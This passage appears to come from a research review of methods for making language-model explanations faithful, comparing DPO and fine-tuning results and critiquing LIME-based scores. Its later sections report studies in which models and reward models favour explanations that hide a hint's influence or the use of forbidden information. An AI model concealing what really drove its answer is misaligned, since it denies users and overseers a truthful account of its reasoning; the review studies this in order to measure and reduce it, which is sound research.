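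Noisy training pairs can't be the only reason for the small gains. Admoni and colleagues also trained models on pairs chosen with Integrated Gradients, which has no sampling noise. For the 8B model on ECQA, this raised the mean from 42.52 to 42.65 when only the explanations came from the trained model, and to 43.66 when the answers did too.

### Other models, datasets and training methods

Models trained on ECQA or ARC-Easy also improved on other datasets, gaining 1.5 to 2.6 points on CODAH and ARC-Challenge when they wrote both the answers and the explanations. When they explained the original model's answers instead, their results ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1.

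Training had little effect on accuracy when models were tested on the dataset they were trained on. But the 8B model trained on ECQA answered 77.7 percent of CODAH questions correctly, down from 81.3 percent before training. The CODAH test set has 278 questions, so the drop is ten more wrong answers and may be due to chance.

Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed. Its worst score on ECQA rose from 10.83 to 10.87 and its best from 36.98 to 37.02, while its median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. A gain of 0.04 points in the worst score is far too small to support Admoni and colleagues' view that the weakest explanations gained most, as in the Llama models, and the median fell by more than 20 times as much.

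They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the best explanations and leaves out the rejected ones. On ECQA, this lowered the 8B model's mean Spearman score by 41 percent, from 18.22 to 10.68, and its best score from 31.30 to 24.47. They conclude that the model must be trained on the contrast between good and bad explanations.

The size of the fall is hard to explain that way. The model was trained on its own explanations, which had above-average scores. Even if those scores had been pure noise, the model would have been imitating a random selection of its explanations, and its average score should have stayed about the same. Something else about the training probably caused the fall.

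Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a similar design in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled step-by-step reasoning from three models, used several faithfulness tests to pick the best and worst samples, and trained on these. Supervised fine-tuning improved the scores by 0.013 on average, about two thirds of DPO's 0.020. It did harm in some cases, and it trailed DPO most for Llama 3.1 8B on one of the two datasets. DPO seems to be the safer choice, but imitating good examples doesn't always do harm.

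### Do the gains depend on LIME?

The gains did not carry over from one attribution method to another. When Admoni and colleagues trained models on Integrated Gradients and scored them with LIME, the mean Spearman scores changed by −0.5 to +0.4 points. They argue that the methods measure different kinds of importance. A less favourable possibility is that training exploits quirks of the method that supplied the pairs.

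They reject this possibility because training on Spearman scores alone also improved cosine scores, by up to 93 percent. They think exploiting noise specific to one method would have made the cosine scores worse.

This reply is weak because both measures compare the same two LIME vectors. The padding tokens that LIME substitutes for hidden words may disrupt the prompt's format, and a trained model might write explanations whose probability drops under the same disruptions as the answer's. Both vectors would then contain the same distortion, so cosine and Spearman would rise even if the explanation depended no more on "sails" than before.

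The cosine gains are also less impressive in points than in percentages. The 93 percent gain was a rise from about 1.1 to 2.1 on a scale that goes up to 100. For the 8B model on ECQA, the mean cosine rose from 8.05 to 9.72 when the trained model wrote both the answers and the explanations, but only to 8.10 when it explained the original model's answers. Nearly all of that gain therefore depended on the new answers, so it is poor evidence that the explanations improved.

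The scores also rose on new questions, so Admoni and colleagues are right that the model can't simply have memorised lucky errors. But training could have raised the scores by making LIME's measurements less noisy, since noise pulls correlations towards zero. If the correlation between repeated LIME rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.59 for both answers and explanations, that alone would raise an average of 18.2 to about 20.7, the whole gain on ECQA. Repeating the LIME runs before and after training would show whether this happened.

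Sun and colleagues show that training on one measure can improve others, though unevenly. Four of their tests alter the model's reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. Training on one of these tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. About 36 would be expected if training had no effect on the other tests. Training models to react to inserted mistakes usually made them worse at a test that checks whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning is rephrased. Scores on CC-SHAP, which they used only for evaluation because it takes so much computation, generally improved whichever test they trained on.

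### Choosing the explanation that looks best

Most developers train chatbots on people's preferences between responses, rather than using attribution scores to select or train explanations. They train a reward model to predict those preferences, then use its scores for new responses to train the chatbot. Neither the people nor the reward model has information about which parts of the input influenced the answer, so this process may favour explanations that hide the real reason.

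Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared responses that gave the same answer but different reasoning. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. They resampled each response ten times to find one that admitted the hint's influence and one that didn't. GPT-4o rated both for how well they followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, it rated the response that didn't admit the influence higher 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on which model had written the responses.

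Some of the hints came with an instruction to ignore them, so an honest response also revealed that the model had disobeyed. But even without that instruction, GPT-4o usually chose the response that concealed the hint's influence. Length may be part of the reason. Always picking the shorter response would have selected the concealing one 69 to 82 percent of the time. GPT-4o was also only a stand-in for a real reward model, and people might choose differently. In Wardatzky and colleagues' study of film recommendations, people preferred longer explanations.

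*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) used real reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B solved maths problems using a prompt that contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the other, it chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a particular profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

They first used the larger reward model to choose the best of 16 responses. In the maths task, this raised accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. Much of the gain probably came from the reward model recognising correct answers, because the advantage of having the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence, because the effect of mentioning the profession on the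 share of stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent.

They also trained the model with DPO on the reward models' highest- and lowest-scored responses. They counted a response as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the prompt contained the forbidden information, and the response didn't disclose that the model used it. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful responses when the model always generated the most likely next token.

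| Task and reward model | Before training | Reward model alone | Reward model told about forbidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 8B | 24.8 | 25.7 | 22.8 |
| Maths, 27B | 24.8 | 27.2 | 23.6 |
| Pronouns, 8B | 13.7 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| Pronouns, 27B | 13.7 | 20.8 | 12.3 |

Ordinary reward models usually made the problem worse. When the researchers took a majority vote over 16 random samples instead, unfaithful responses to the maths problems rose from 27 to 34 percent with both reward models. In the pronoun task, they rose from 14 to 25 percent with the larger reward model and fell to 10 percent with the smaller one. These figures cover changes in both the answers and the explanations, because the model wrote them together. The comparison by Chua and Evans is closer to choosing among PSCB's explanations, where the answer is fixed.

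The last column shows the results of a possible remedy. Ferreira and colleagues removed the forbidden information and ran the model again. If the original answer was correct or stereotyped and the new one wasn't, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the information. The reward model could then penalise hidden use as well as open use. In every row of the table, this led to fewer unfaithful responses than using the reward model alone.

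*RewardExplainer* (2026) also trains an explainer on preference data built from the outcomes of direct tests. The explainer proposes reasons why a reward model scores one response above another, and the method tests each proposed explanation by intervention.

Ferreira and colleagues see the need for good altered prompts as a central difficulty of their approach. In their two tasks, they knew in advance what the model's explanation might leave out and could remove it from the prompt. For an ordinary question, such as the one about sails, someone would first have to work out which words to change.
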